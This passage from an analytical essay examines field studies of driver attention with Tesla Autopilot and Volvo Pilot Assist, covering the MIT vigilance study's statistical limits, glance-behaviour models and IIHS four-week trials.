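The project recruited owners through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth, and paid them for their time. The driver who commented on Slashdot had contacted MIT after seeing a flyer at a Tesla service center in Watertown, Massachusetts. Niedermeyer objects that this method attracts Tesla fans, some of them shareholders, who might drive more carefully to make Autopilot look good. Another Slashdot commenter pointed out that anyone who signs up must be comfortable being filmed.

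These objections are reasonable, but the direction of the bias is uncertain. Enthusiasts may know the system's limits better than other owners, but they may also trust it more. The Slashdot participant said he remembered the cameras, and paid extra attention because of them, perhaps 1% of the time. That is one person's impression, but it is plausible for someone who has had cameras in his car for months or years.

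Niedermeyer's objection to screening and training seems misplaced. The MIT project did check the records of people who borrowed its cars, and it trained them, but the training covered Volvo's Pilot Assist and Cadillac's Super Cruise. Most, if not all, of the Tesla drivers used their own cars and probably received no such preparation, which makes the Tesla results more natural in this respect than those from the borrowed cars.

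In a post on the Tesla Motors Club forum, Fridman asked owners to take a 3-to-15-minute survey to check whether the results held "across the larger population". A survey of fan forum members is a poor test of that, because the project had recruited from similar places and owners cannot report hazards they never noticed.

### What zero failures can rule out

A Slashdot commenter objected that a rate of 0% is not believable without a confidence interval, since there had already been crashes in which Autopilot users failed to respond. The rule of three is the usual way to bound a rate when no events have occurred. If failures happen independently, on average once every *m* miles, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−n/m). Setting this to 5% gives n/m = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the data can rule out any *m* below about n/3 at 95% confidence.

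The drivers had no failures in 112,400 miles on Autopilot, which is compatible with their missing a critical situation, or responding too late, as often as once every 37,500 miles (*n*/3). At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year on Autopilot would have such a failure about once every four years, and there would be about 27,000 in a billion miles.

This calculation favors the study because it assumes that the annotators reviewed every disengagement on those miles, that they would have recognized any failure, and that every failure left a clip to review. The example of the 1,000 hazards shows that the last assumption is false.

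The recordings contained no late responses and no crashes, so the same arithmetic applies to both. Teslarati's *Tesla MIT study concludes that drivers maintain vigilance when using Autopilot* cites an NHTSA figure from about 2018 of one crash per 436,000 miles for all US vehicles. The MIT data could not rule out a crash rate almost 12 times as high. The national rate has since changed by far less than that, so a newer figure would lead to the same conclusion.

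The table gives the chance that a group of drivers would cover 112,400 miles without a crash, for different true crash rates.

| Crash rate compared with the US average | Chance of no crash in 112,400 miles |
|---|---|
| The same | 77% |
| Twice as high | 60% |
| Five times as high | 28% |
| Ten times as high | 8% |

Even drivers who crashed twice as often as average would more likely than not have finished the study without a crash. A study would need about 1.3 million crash-free Autopilot miles to show with 95% confidence that Autopilot drivers crash no more often than average. The benchmark should probably be lower than the average crash rate, because people used Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets.

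Deaths are much rarer. In the interview, Musk put US road deaths at almost 40,000 a year, and Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, or about 75 million miles per death. Drivers in the MIT study covered less than 0.2% of those 75 million miles on Autopilot.

### Many miles from few drivers

The rule of three treats each mile as independent evidence, but the miles came from a small group of people. Fridman and colleagues list 23 Teslas in their description of the project. If 23 drivers produced all of the Autopilot miles, each covered about 4,900 on average. Drivers probably differ in how careful they are, so the last thousand miles from a careful driver add little evidence about how anyone else behaves.

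Suppose that nine in ten Tesla drivers never miss a critical situation and the tenth misses one every 1,000 miles. If they all drive the same distance, the average is one miss per 10,000 miles, nearly four times the limit that the rule of three gave. But a random sample of 23 drivers has about a 9% chance (0.9 to the power of 23) of including none of the careless ones, and there would then be no misses however far they drove. Because 9% is more than 5%, the data do not rule out this population at the 95% level.

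Counted by driver instead of by mile, the zero is consistent with up to about 12% of Tesla drivers being careless. Even this assumes that the 23 drivers were a random sample of owners, which they were not. If careless drivers are less likely to volunteer for a study that films them, the true share could be higher. Adding 100 new drivers would improve the estimate much more than collecting another 100,000 miles from the same people.

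### How Musk and the press used the result

The MIT project page, as quoted in a forum thread called *MIT study shows humans remain vigilant on Autopilot*, says that drivers in the data set "appear to maintain a relatively high degree of functional vigilance". Headlines omitted "appear", "relatively" and "functional" and reported that Tesla drivers remain vigilant. Rei called the results conclusive but also repeated the warning that better systems may make drivers worse.

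Teslarati made a more consequential mistake by reporting that the data came from over a billion miles driven by Tesla owners, about 35% of them with Autopilot. The reported distance is about 3,000 times the actual one. If drivers had covered 350 million Autopilot miles without a failure, the failure rate would be at most one per 117 million miles by the rule of three, and the study would have been very strong evidence of safety.

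Musk quoted the abstract on Twitter. In The Drive, Niedermeyer accuses Musk of leaving out the team's caveats and lists the quotation among Tesla safety claims he considers misleading. Niedermeyer also discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter over earlier criticism, that this had affected his view of the work, and that he did not give Fridman space to respond in the article. The notes for *Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study*, an episode of the podcast Autonocast, describe the finding as one that "bucks all the existing research". Niedermeyer co-hosts the episode, so it is not independent of his article.

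Tesla contacted Fridman after the paper came out and offered him the interview with Musk. In his introduction, Fridman said that Tesla had never funded his research, that he had never owned a Tesla or its stock, and that he chose the questions himself. He told Musk that his drivers were "just a small subset" and asked whether the results would hold for everyone, including a minority whose vigilance might decline with use. He also described the drivers as present and looking at the road when they took over, a stronger claim than the paper's judgments about the timing of takeovers.

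Musk did not answer the question about the wider population. He said the system was improving so quickly that drivers' vigilance would soon stop mattering, and that by 2020 at the latest a human who intervened would make the car less safe. Fridman disagreed about monitoring and argued that a camera facing the driver was likely to help in the short and long term. Five years later, Tesla adopted such a camera as its main check on attention, and in 2025 it still required drivers to supervise with their hands on the wheel.

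## Where drivers look and place their hands when Autopilot is switched off

Alberto Morando, Pnina Gershon, Bruce Mehler and Bryan Reimer used recordings from the same MIT project to study where drivers look in the seconds around a takeover, which Fridman's annotators did not judge. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021) compares where drivers looked shortly before and shortly after they switched Autopilot off. Their second paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), also covers what drivers did with their hands, starting from the moment they switched Autopilot on. In both papers, drivers looked down and at the center screen more with Autopilot on, and in the second they did so as soon as the system was running.

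The cars in the project were Tesla's Model S and Model X, according to Electrek, and the recordings went back to 2016. In those years, Autopilot monitored drivers only through the steering wheel. Ulitskaya (2021) reports in *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged* that Tesla did not begin monitoring Model 3 and Model Y drivers with a cabin camera until 2021.

### Thirty seconds around each disengagement

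The first paper covers 290 driver-initiated disengagements on highways, which the authors describe as non-critical. According to Business Insider, the drivers came mainly from greater Boston, and the researchers measured their glances during 20 seconds with Autopilot on and the 10 seconds after it went off.

Some news reports overstated the study's size. Ulitskaya and The Independent's *Tesla drivers are 'inattentive' when using Autopilot* both reported the 290 disengagements as 290 people. The project had recorded only 23 Teslas by 2017, and the second paper used 16 owners, so the number of drivers was probably a few dozen at most. Loveday (2021), in *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*, wrote that the data came from about 500,000 miles of Autopilot driving, but that appears to be the distance for all the Tesla recordings, including manual driving. The 290 epochs total about two hours and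 25 minutes, or roughly 160 miles at highway speed.

Morando and colleagues classified off-road glances at the mirrors and side windows as driving-related. They classified glances down, for example at a phone or the driver's lap, and glances at the center stack, the part of the dashboard with Tesla's large touchscreen, as unrelated to driving. The "unrelated" label is only approximate, because the touchscreen also shows the map. However, the Model S and Model X show speed and Autopilot's status on a separate display behind the wheel, so drivers had little need to look at the center screen to supervise the system.

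### Which glances the 22% describes

The most widely quoted result is that 22% of glances down and at the center stack lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% after drivers switched it off. Morando and colleagues found that glances to these areas were the most frequent and the longest off-road glances with Autopilot on. CarAdvice's *Tesla drivers take their eyes off the road when using Autopilot* misreported the 4% as a share of drivers, which would mean that almost nobody looked away for more than two seconds in manual driving.

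Ebel and colleagues, who cite the paper in their study of touchscreens, put the increase in long glances at 425%. This matches a rise from 4.2% to 22%, because a 425% increase means multiplying by 5.25. They also report that the mean glance became only 0.3 seconds longer.

To see how both figures can be right, suppose that every short glance lasts one second and every long one lasts 2.7 seconds.

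| | Long glances | Mean glance | Share of glance time in long glances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4% | 1.07 seconds | 10% |
| Autopilot | 22% | 1.37 seconds | 43% |

The durations are invented, but they reproduce the reported 0.3 seconds. The last column matters most for safety, because a hazard is more likely to arise during a long glance than a short one. If a hazard arose at a random moment while the driver was looking down or at the screen, it would occur during a long glance about four times as often with Autopilot on as with it off. Gaspar and Carney saw a similar pattern in the Tesla commuters they studied.

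Ulitskaya compares the Tesla results with two earlier studies, from 2013 and 2018, of other cars that had ACC with lane centering. In those studies, 8% to 11% of glances down or at the center controls lasted more than two seconds. Autopilot may encourage longer glances than those systems did, or Tesla's bigger screen may attract them. The studies also used different drivers, roads and coding, so the difference is weak evidence about Autopilot itself.

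According to ScienceAlert, drivers were more likely to make driving-related glances, to the side windows, side mirrors and rearview mirror, when driving manually. A driver who rarely checks the mirrors with Autopilot on knows less about the traffic alongside and behind, and would need that knowledge to swerve safely if the system failed.

### What the ten seconds after a disengagement can show

The manual driving in the first paper is unusual because all of it comes from the ten seconds after a driver decided to take over. Drivers presumably had a reason, such as an exit or a lane change, and both require looking at the mirrors and windows and leave less time for a phone. The comparison therefore combines the effect of turning off Autopilot with the effect of whatever the driver wanted to do next. The mirror result is the most likely to be affected.

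Drivers on a quiet stretch of manual driving would probably look away more than these drivers did in the first ten seconds after Autopilot was switched off. That could explain part of the difference from the NHTSA study, in which Russell and colleagues used random clips of manual driving and found no clear effect.

The Autopilot half of each clip may be unusual too, because drivers may look up a few seconds before they take over. The last 20 seconds would then make them seem more attentive than they were earlier in the trip, which would make Autopilot's effect look smaller. The choice of manual driving would make the effect look bigger, and the 290 clips alone are not enough to tell which error is larger.

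Some disengagements may not have been deliberate. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), also based on the MIT recordings, used statistical models of 98 trips by two Tesla drivers and linked even small steering movements and small speed changes to Autopilot switching off. A driver who nudged the wheel too hard while reading a message would appear to have ended Autopilot on purpose.

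### How the glance model works

Morando and colleagues wanted more than a comparison of averages. They built a model that generates artificial sequences of glances resembling those of real drivers. It has two components, one for how long a glance lasts and one for where the driver looks next. To generate a sequence, a computer uses them in turn:

1. Start with the driver looking somewhere, such as at the road ahead.
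2. Draw a duration at random from the range that is typical for that place, given whether Autopilot is on.
3. Draw the next place at random. From the center screen, for example, the eyes will usually return to the road.
4. Repeat until the sequence is long enough, changing to the manual-driving probabilities at the moment of disengagement.

One simulated driver might look ahead for 2.6 seconds, at the screen for 2.3 seconds and ahead again for 1.9 seconds. The next run would give a different sequence, and thousands of runs would show what share of drivers have their eyes off the road at each moment.

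The researchers fitted both components to the 290 epochs with Bayesian generalized linear mixed models. Generalized models can handle data that do not follow a bell curve. These include glance durations, which cannot be negative and a few of which are very long, and the next place a driver looks, which is a category rather than a number. Mixed models give each driver personal tendencies and treat them as a sample from a wider population. This keeps drivers with many disengagements from dominating the average and lets the researchers simulate a new driver by drawing new tendencies. Bayesian fitting produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one, so the simulations include uncertainty due to the small sample.

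In *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, Morando, Victor and Dozza had already applied this type of statistical model to stretches of manual and automated driving in which people looked back and forth between the road and something else.

In the Autopilot model, drivers spent less time looking ahead with Autopilot on because their off-road glances became longer while their on-road glances stayed about the same length. For example, a driver who looks ahead for three seconds at a time and away for 0.8 seconds is watching the road 79% of the time. If each look away lasts 1.1 seconds instead, this falls to 73%. To stay at 79%, the driver would have to look ahead for about 4.1 seconds at a time, and the drivers in the study did not compensate in this way.

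Morando and colleagues report that the model replicates the observed glance pattern across drivers. This suggests that its two components capture what these drivers did around a voluntary disengagement. Predicting the glances of owners who were not in the data, or glances during an uneventful half hour mid-trip, would be a harder test.

A model of this kind can also go wrong if the next glance depends only on the current one. Someone halfway through typing a message will look back at the phone sooner than someone who glanced at it once, but such a model treats them the same. It would therefore generate too few of the glance clusters that Gaspar and Carney found.

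The authors intend the model as a reference for assessing safety and for setting design targets for systems that manage drivers' attention. Before building an alert, an engineer could run simulated glances through one version that sounds after the driver looks away from the road for two seconds and another that sounds after four. The results would show how often each version would interrupt a typical driver and how many long glances it would catch.

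A safety analyst could also add a hazard, such as a car ahead braking, at a random point in each simulated sequence and measure how long the eyes take to return to the road. Estimating crash risk from these delays requires further assumptions about reaction times, braking and what the automation does. The random timing is also an assumption, and it is wrong if drivers can tell when a hazard is likely and look up beforehand.

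### Hands off the wheel from the start

The second paper addresses one weakness of the first by also examining the moment when drivers switched Autopilot on. The researchers coded glances and steering-wheel control for 16 Tesla owners around engagements, around driver-initiated disengagements, and during steady use in between. All driving was on highways with free-flowing traffic, so a sudden change in traffic is unlikely to explain a change in behavior.

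Immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, glances down and at the center stack rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. The paper's wording leaves unclear whether the 32% is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. A driver who was hands-free 10% of the time before would be hands-free about 13% of the time afterwards in the first case and 42% in the second.

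Drivers looked away more and took their hands off the wheel more, and both changes lasted until they approached the next disengagement. These are averages, so drivers may not have done both at the same moment. The overlap matters because a driver who is looking down with both hands off the wheel has to look up, work out what is happening and find the wheel before steering, while a driver who is watching the road with both hands off only has to find the wheel.

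A Tesla spokesperson told The Independent that at highway speeds, drivers typically receive a warning every 30 seconds or less if the car does not detect their hands. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds. A driver who turned the wheel slightly at each warning could spend most of a trip hands-free, without any monitoring of where they were looking.

Morando and colleagues tested whether drivers supervise less the longer automation stays active. They found that the change was immediate and then held steady, which is evidence against a vigilance decrement as the main cause, because a decrement would take time to develop. A decrement may still have occurred as well, since drivers can keep looking at the road while noticing less and less.

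The result fits two other explanations about equally well. The owners may have become complacent over months of earlier use and returned to the same habits whenever they switched Autopilot on. Or they may have chosen to look away from the road ever since their first trips, as Hutchins predicted. Recordings of people who already own the car cannot show which explanation is right. A steady level within each trip also does not rule out change over longer periods. In the month-long study of Model 3 drivers, IIHS found that the longer people used Autopilot, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after an alert.

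A driver may also switch Autopilot on because they already want to look at the phone, for example to answer a message. Autopilot would still affect the driver's attention if they would otherwise have waited until the next stop. But if they would have answered anyway, part of the jump reflects when people choose to use Autopilot rather than any effect of the system on attention.

In the first paper, the authors suggest that drivers may misunderstand what the system can do, and that its usually good performance reinforces the mistake. The Independent reports that they also mention boredom. Such a misunderstanding is close to complacency and fits an immediate change in experienced owners. Boredom fits less well because it should take time to build up, unless drivers were already bored when they switched Autopilot on.

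### Whether drivers look back in time

Loveday, writing for a site that covers electric cars, argues that the behavior in these findings may be harmless because drivers who know Autopilot well may glance away when they feel comfortable and pay closer attention when they expect the system to struggle, such as in construction zones or bad weather. The MIT functional vigilance study is based on much the same idea.

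In a paper quoted by CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021), Morando and colleagues write that looking off-road does not "automatically imply distraction or inattention". They add that nobody knows how much attention a driver using automation must pay to be at least as safe as in a conventional car. With lane centering on, a two-second look away is less likely to end in a drift out of the lane than in manual driving.

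The second paper gives the objection some support. Drivers looked away and kept their hands off the wheel until they approached a disengagement, which suggests that they prepared before taking over. But they chose when to take over, and anyone about to take an exit will look for it first. Their preparation is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to hazards they did not choose, such as a car cutting in or stopped traffic around a bend, which give less notice. The first paper's clips contain few if any such events because they come only from non-critical disengagements that drivers started. They also lack cases in which the system gives up control by itself, which would be a better test because the driver does not pick the time.

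The other results count somewhat against the objection. We might expect drivers who were rationing their attention to look ahead for longer between glances away, and these drivers did not. They could still have been choosing safe moments to look away, because someone who picks up a phone only on an empty, straight road has no need for longer looks ahead. To find out, researchers would have to compare glances on easy and difficult stretches with the automation on. Ebel and colleagues did something like this, and their few recordings of fast curves suggest that drivers were no more careful there with lane centering on. Drivers may not have considered a curve difficult if the car steered through it well, and the same habit could lead them to miss a curve that the car could not handle.

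How much the objection matters depends on how many hazards drivers can foresee. If they foresee nine in ten and always look up for those, the tenth would still arrive at a more or less random point in their glances, and the model's long glances would be the right ones to use for it. The simulation would overstate the total danger about tenfold if it treated every hazard as a surprise, but it could still be right that surprises are more dangerous with Autopilot on. Neither paper measured the share of hazards that drivers foresee, and it can't be estimated from clips chosen around voluntary takeovers.

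## How behavior changes over four weeks of use

Morando and colleagues studied Tesla owners who already knew Autopilot, so they could not tell when the drivers' habits had formed. Researchers from IIHS and MIT could watch habits form because they lent cars to volunteers and filmed them from the first trip. They ran the study around Boston between November 2016 and May 2019. The volunteers took turns borrowing two 2017 Volvo S90 sedans for four weeks each, and the researchers compared weeks 1 and 2 with weeks 3 and 4.

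### A corrected first result

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported the first findings, from 20 volunteers. Ten drove the S90, which had ACC and Pilot Assist, and ten drove a Range Rover Evoque, which had ACC but no lane centering. The study counted drivers as inattentive when they handled a phone or the car's electronics, or took both hands off the wheel. When the drivers first received the cars, they were about equally attentive with and without automation. After a month, the S90 drivers were more than twice as likely to be inattentive with Pilot Assist as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as in manual driving.

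IIHS then found errors in how the team had coded the S90 video. The team recoded all of it and dropped the Evoque drivers, whose video had no apparent errors but hadn't gone through the same checks. The journal paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), therefore covers only the ten S90 drivers. The corrected effects were larger, at more than three times for inattention and 17 times for hands-off driving.

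The corrected figure of 17 probably compares Pilot Assist with manual driving, as the original 12 did, although IIHS's correction note describes it as a comparison with the start of the study. In a later analysis of the same drivers, the odds of hands-off driving with Pilot Assist in weeks 3 and 4 were 17.4 times the odds in manual driving during those weeks, but 9.55 times the odds with Pilot Assist in weeks 1 and 2.

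### Three groups and two software updates

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added 19 drivers, in groups B and C, to the original ten, who became group A. Group A's results are a reanalysis of the 2021 data, so their agreement with the 2021 paper is not a replication, and only groups B and C provide new evidence. The main change in the reanalysis was that the team counted eating, grooming and reading among the tasks that occupy the eyes and hands, whereas in 2021 it had grouped them with voice tasks.

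The researchers split the drivers into groups because a Volvo dealer twice updated the cars' software during routine service without the team's request. The dealer's paperwork for the June 2017 update gave few details. A researcher who knew both cars drove about 60 miles on familiar highways and found that Pilot Assist now steered almost continuously. Before the update, it had often gone inactive in tunnels, sharp curves and places with poor lane markings. Volvo later told the team that the updates also let drivers steer more themselves before lane centering became inactive.

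The July 2018 update changed the warnings that appear when the car detects no hands on the wheel. Drivers saw a picture of two hands holding a wheel, which turned from amber to red while the tones repeated and then pulsed. If the driver still did not steer, Pilot Assist switched itself off, as it had before the update.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
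| Software | Original | After the first update | After both updates |
| Highway driving required | 30 minutes each way, 5 days a week | Same as A | 100 miles a week, over 3 to 4 days of commuting |
| Emphasis of training | Limits of the system | Same as A | Benefits of the system |
| Hours analyzed | 35.6 | 28.9 | 74.3 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

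Of the 29 volunteers, 22 had never driven a car with ACC. After the project's usual training, the volunteers could use the automation as they liked.

### Time spent on other tasks

Analysts marked when drivers were doing visual-manual tasks, which use the eyes and hands, such as holding or typing on a phone, touching the center screen or steering-wheel buttons, eating, grooming and reading. The analysis does not include where drivers looked, so it has no figures for long glances. Reagan and colleagues kept only driving above 25 mph on limited-access roads with video clear enough to code, which left 138.8 hours, or about 8,600 miles.

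| Share of time on visual-manual tasks | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In weeks 1 and 2, drivers in groups A and B did fewer non-driving tasks with Pilot Assist than without it. In weeks 3 and 4, the share of Pilot Assist time they spent on these tasks more than tripled, exceeding their share in manual driving. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on non-driving tasks in both two-week periods, roughly twice its share in manual driving.

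The next table gives the odds ratios from the statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals. An interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no difference.

| Odds of a visual-manual task | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 against weeks 1–2 | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |
| Manual, weeks 3–4 against weeks 1–2 | 1.39 (1.04–1.85) | 0.87 (0.59–1.30) | 1.53 (1.26–1.86) |
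| Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 1–2 | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
| Pilot Assist against manual, weeks 3–4 | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |

Group A's rise from 5.7% to 18.8% is not quite statistically significant. Group B's rise is significant, but it is based on only 0.6 hours of Pilot Assist driving in weeks 3 and 4. So one of the two groups that provide new evidence shows the growth reported in 2021, and the other shows no growth.

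IIHS's statement that all three groups did such tasks more often with Pilot Assist than without it is true of weeks 3 and 4. Over the whole month, with each half weighted by its hours, it is true only of group C, which spent about 32% of its time on tasks with Pilot Assist and 17% without it. Group A spent about 11% with Pilot Assist and 14% without it, and group B about 11% and 12%.

Group C's 30% or more also needs interpretation, because holding a phone counted as a visual-manual task. Across all its driving, group C held a phone 9.0% of the time and manipulated one only 0.5% of the time. It was on hands-free calls 9.4% of the time, compared with 1.4% in group A and 0.3% in group B. Some of these drivers may have spent their commutes on speakerphone with the phone in one hand. They could have looked at the road almost the whole time, though with only one hand free to steer. The published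 tables do not separate the tasks by driver, so one or two people could account for much of the group's total.

### Hands off the wheel

| Share of time with both hands off | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Group B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Group C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

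In weeks 3 and 4, the odds of hands-off driving were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as with manual driving in group A (interval 3.44 to 87.9) and 8.44 times as high in group C (2.55 to 27.0). Group C's odds ratio had already been 11.3 (5.52 to 23.2) in weeks 1 and 2. Group B almost never let go of the wheel, so the model could not estimate the ratio for that group.

The 17.4 is large partly because drivers so rarely took their hands off the wheel in manual driving. It also comes from very little video. Group A's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for 1.0 hours in weeks 3 and 4, and their hands were off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or just under four minutes. The hands-off episodes averaged 11.1 seconds, so there were about 20 of them. Their lengths varied widely, and a few long ones probably made up much of the total. The video is enough to show that some drivers in group A took their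 hands off more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Phone manipulation in group A was also too rare to measure the change precisely. Its share of Pilot Assist time rose from 1.3% to 6.3%, but by the same calculation, that is about two episodes in weeks 1 and 2 and seven in weeks 3 and 4. The odds ratio for the change was 6.57, with an interval from 0.04 to 1,065. The odds ratio comparing Pilot Assist with manual driving in weeks 3 and 4 is more precise, at 3.35 (1.54 to 7.28).

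Reagan and colleagues made 91 comparisons of this kind at the usual 5% significance threshold. If nothing had differed, about five would have been significant by chance, but roughly 40 were. Behavior clearly varied with the automation and the stage of the month, even if some individual results are due to chance.

The analyzed hours are also far fewer than the drivers' commutes would suggest. A commuter with 30 minutes of highway driving each way would cover about 20 hours in four weeks, or 200 hours for a group of ten, but the analysis includes only 35.6 hours for group A. The team left out slow traffic and poor video, such as night driving, and some people may have driven less than they said. Drivers in groups A and B may therefore have had several times more practice with Pilot Assist than the analyzed hours indicate.

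### Why group C may have started high

Group C differed from the other groups in several ways. Its drivers drove much more on highways, where Pilot Assist works best. Their trainers had stressed the system's benefits, and a researcher demonstrated it before they tried it, whereas the trainers of groups A and B had stressed its limits and let the drivers try it immediately. Group C also had both software updates. Reagan told IIHS that the team could not be sure the software caused the differences between the groups.

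The June 2017 update seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because group B also had it, yet its drivers barely used Pilot Assist and began the month doing few secondary tasks. The July 2018 update strengthened the warnings, and hands-off episodes in group C were short, at about four seconds, which Volvo's representatives considered consistent with the design. But the stronger warnings don't necessarily make drivers more attentive, because they depend on steering-wheel torque. A driver can satisfy them while holding the wheel with one hand and a phone with the other.

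In the later journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that high exposure to highways, where the system performs well, may have led to the more immediate increase in secondary tasks in group C. The amount of use fits this explanation. In the analyzed data, drivers in group C used Pilot Assist for an average of about two hours each in weeks 1 and 2, while drivers in group A averaged 16 minutes over the entire month and those in group B averaged 18.

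If drivers adapt with hours of use rather than calendar weeks, group C's drivers could have finished adapting within their first few commutes. A two-week average would hide this because most of the two weeks would come after the change. Researchers could check this with the existing video by ordering each driver's trips by hours of Pilot Assist use and looking at the first hour. If group C's drivers were already spending a third of that hour on other tasks, they probably brought the habit with them or picked it up in training. If they started near group A's 5.7%, the three groups would be going through the same process at different speeds.

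### Trust, familiarity and drivers who gave up

Reagan and colleagues attribute the growth in groups A and B to trust. In their account, drivers watch the system closely until they have seen it work, then divert attention to other things. Dunn and colleagues similarly propose that drivers pass through a novelty phase before they come to rely on the system. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports a consistent result from a separate trial, in which 14 newcomers to Tesla's Autopilot looked away more around its alerts as the month went on. The early caution of groups A and B is consistent with on-road tests by McDonnell and colleagues, who found that newcomers' workload on a first drive was about the same with and without the system.

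The Volvo drivers answered surveys about their attitudes to technology at the start and end of the month, but the 2024 paper doesn't report the results. The researchers infer trust from the behavior that trust is supposed to explain. It would be better evidence to show that the drivers who came to trust Pilot Assist most also took up the most secondary tasks.

Drivers may also have relaxed because they had grown used to the car, the screen and the cameras. If so, they would also do more secondary tasks in manual driving, and two of the groups did. The share of manual driving time that Group A spent on secondary tasks rose from 12.1% to 16.8%, and its odds of manipulating a phone in manual driving roughly quadrupled. Group C's share in manual driving rose too, while its share with Pilot Assist barely changed, so the gap between the two modes narrowed over the month.

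But familiarity cannot explain most of the change in groups A and B. Group A's odds of doing a secondary task rose by a factor of 3.28 with Pilot Assist and 1.39 without it, a ratio of about 2.4. The ratio in group B was about five, because secondary tasks became slightly less common in manual driving. Both ratios are imprecise because the numbers behind them are, but they suggest an effect specific to the automation.

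Another possibility is that individual drivers behaved the same throughout, and the cautious ones stopped using the system. Use of Pilot Assist across all three groups fell from 22.0 hours in weeks 1 and 2 to 9.5 hours in weeks 3 and 4, or from about 28% to 16% of driving time. In the model, the odds of using ACC or Pilot Assist in the later weeks were 0.90 times the earlier odds (0.85 to 0.95).

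Suppose that eight of group A's ten drivers spent 2.4% of their Pilot Assist time on other tasks, the remaining two spent 18.8%, and all ten used the system equally. The group's average would be 5.7%. If the eight then stopped using the system, the average would rise to 18.8%, even though the other two were no more distracted than before. This extreme case reproduces all of group A's rise, although the two remaining drivers would have had to triple their use to produce the hours recorded.

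Reagan and colleagues wrote that drivers who tried the automation cautiously and then decided against it had probably accentuated the differences. Drivers needed trips in both halves of the month to be included, but did not need to have used Pilot Assist in both. The model accounted for the similarity between observations of the same driver, but this does not necessarily remove the effect of drivers giving up Pilot Assist. Comparing each driver only with their own earlier Pilot Assist use would remove it, but few drivers in groups A and B may have had enough hours of use in both halves.

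Group C's results are some evidence that this explanation doesn't always hold. The group's use of Pilot Assist fell by more than half, but the share of time its drivers spent on secondary tasks hardly changed. Either its cautious and relaxed drivers reduced their use by similar amounts, or it had few cautious drivers to begin with.

If trust erodes supervision, someone who buys a car with partial automation today will be less attentive next month. If cautious drivers instead stop using the system, no individual becomes less attentive, but the remaining users are those most likely to look away. In both cases, inattentive drivers would account for most of the miles driven with automation. A better introduction to the system might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

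### Cruise control without steering

Changes with ACC alone were smaller and went in different directions. The share of time on visual-manual tasks rose from 7.6% to 9.8% in group A and from 14.7% to 16.3% in group B, but fell from 18.7% to 17.9% in group C. None of these changes was significant. In all three groups, drivers using ACC ate, groomed or did similar tasks more in weeks 3 and 4 and handled electronics less, although the drop was not significant in group A. Compared with manual driving, group A did fewer secondary tasks with ACC in both halves of the month, whereas group B did more in weeks 3 and 4.

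In group C, hands-off driving with ACC appeared to increase in weeks 3 and 4, but one participant accounted for 87% of it. This driver often steered with a leg, even at over 55 mph with lane centering off. The analysts coded leg steering as steering, but dark clothing against a dark interior sometimes made it hard to see.

*Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) appears to cover the Evoque drivers whom IIHS had dropped. Ten volunteers borrowed cars for four weeks, and their odds of inattention increased more with ACC than in manual driving. But phone manipulation and hands-off driving increased only in manual driving. ACC may therefore encourage some inattention as drivers get used to it, without the marked change in hands-off driving seen with Pilot Assist in group A. The likely reason for this difference is that drivers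 using ACC still have to steer.

### Beyond the first month

Four weeks may be too short for habits to settle, especially for people who rarely drive on highways. The longest follow-up with a proper baseline is a Dutch study, *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022). Volunteers drove a car manually for a month, then could use its automation for about two more months. They already knew the car and the cameras by then, which largely rules out growing familiarity with either as an explanation for later changes in their behavior.

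The study had 20 participants and five car models, but the researchers could tell when the automation was on only in the Tesla Model S and the BMW 540i, which left ten drivers. The Tesla drivers used Level 2 automation for 63% of their highway time and the BMW drivers for 57%, far more than the Boston volunteers. Their use changed little over the first 12 weeks that automation was available. The eight participants whose details are known were all men and drove 30,000 to 40,000 km a year, so they resembled group C more than A or B. This suggests that heavy highway drivers may keep using the system, though group C's own use fell.

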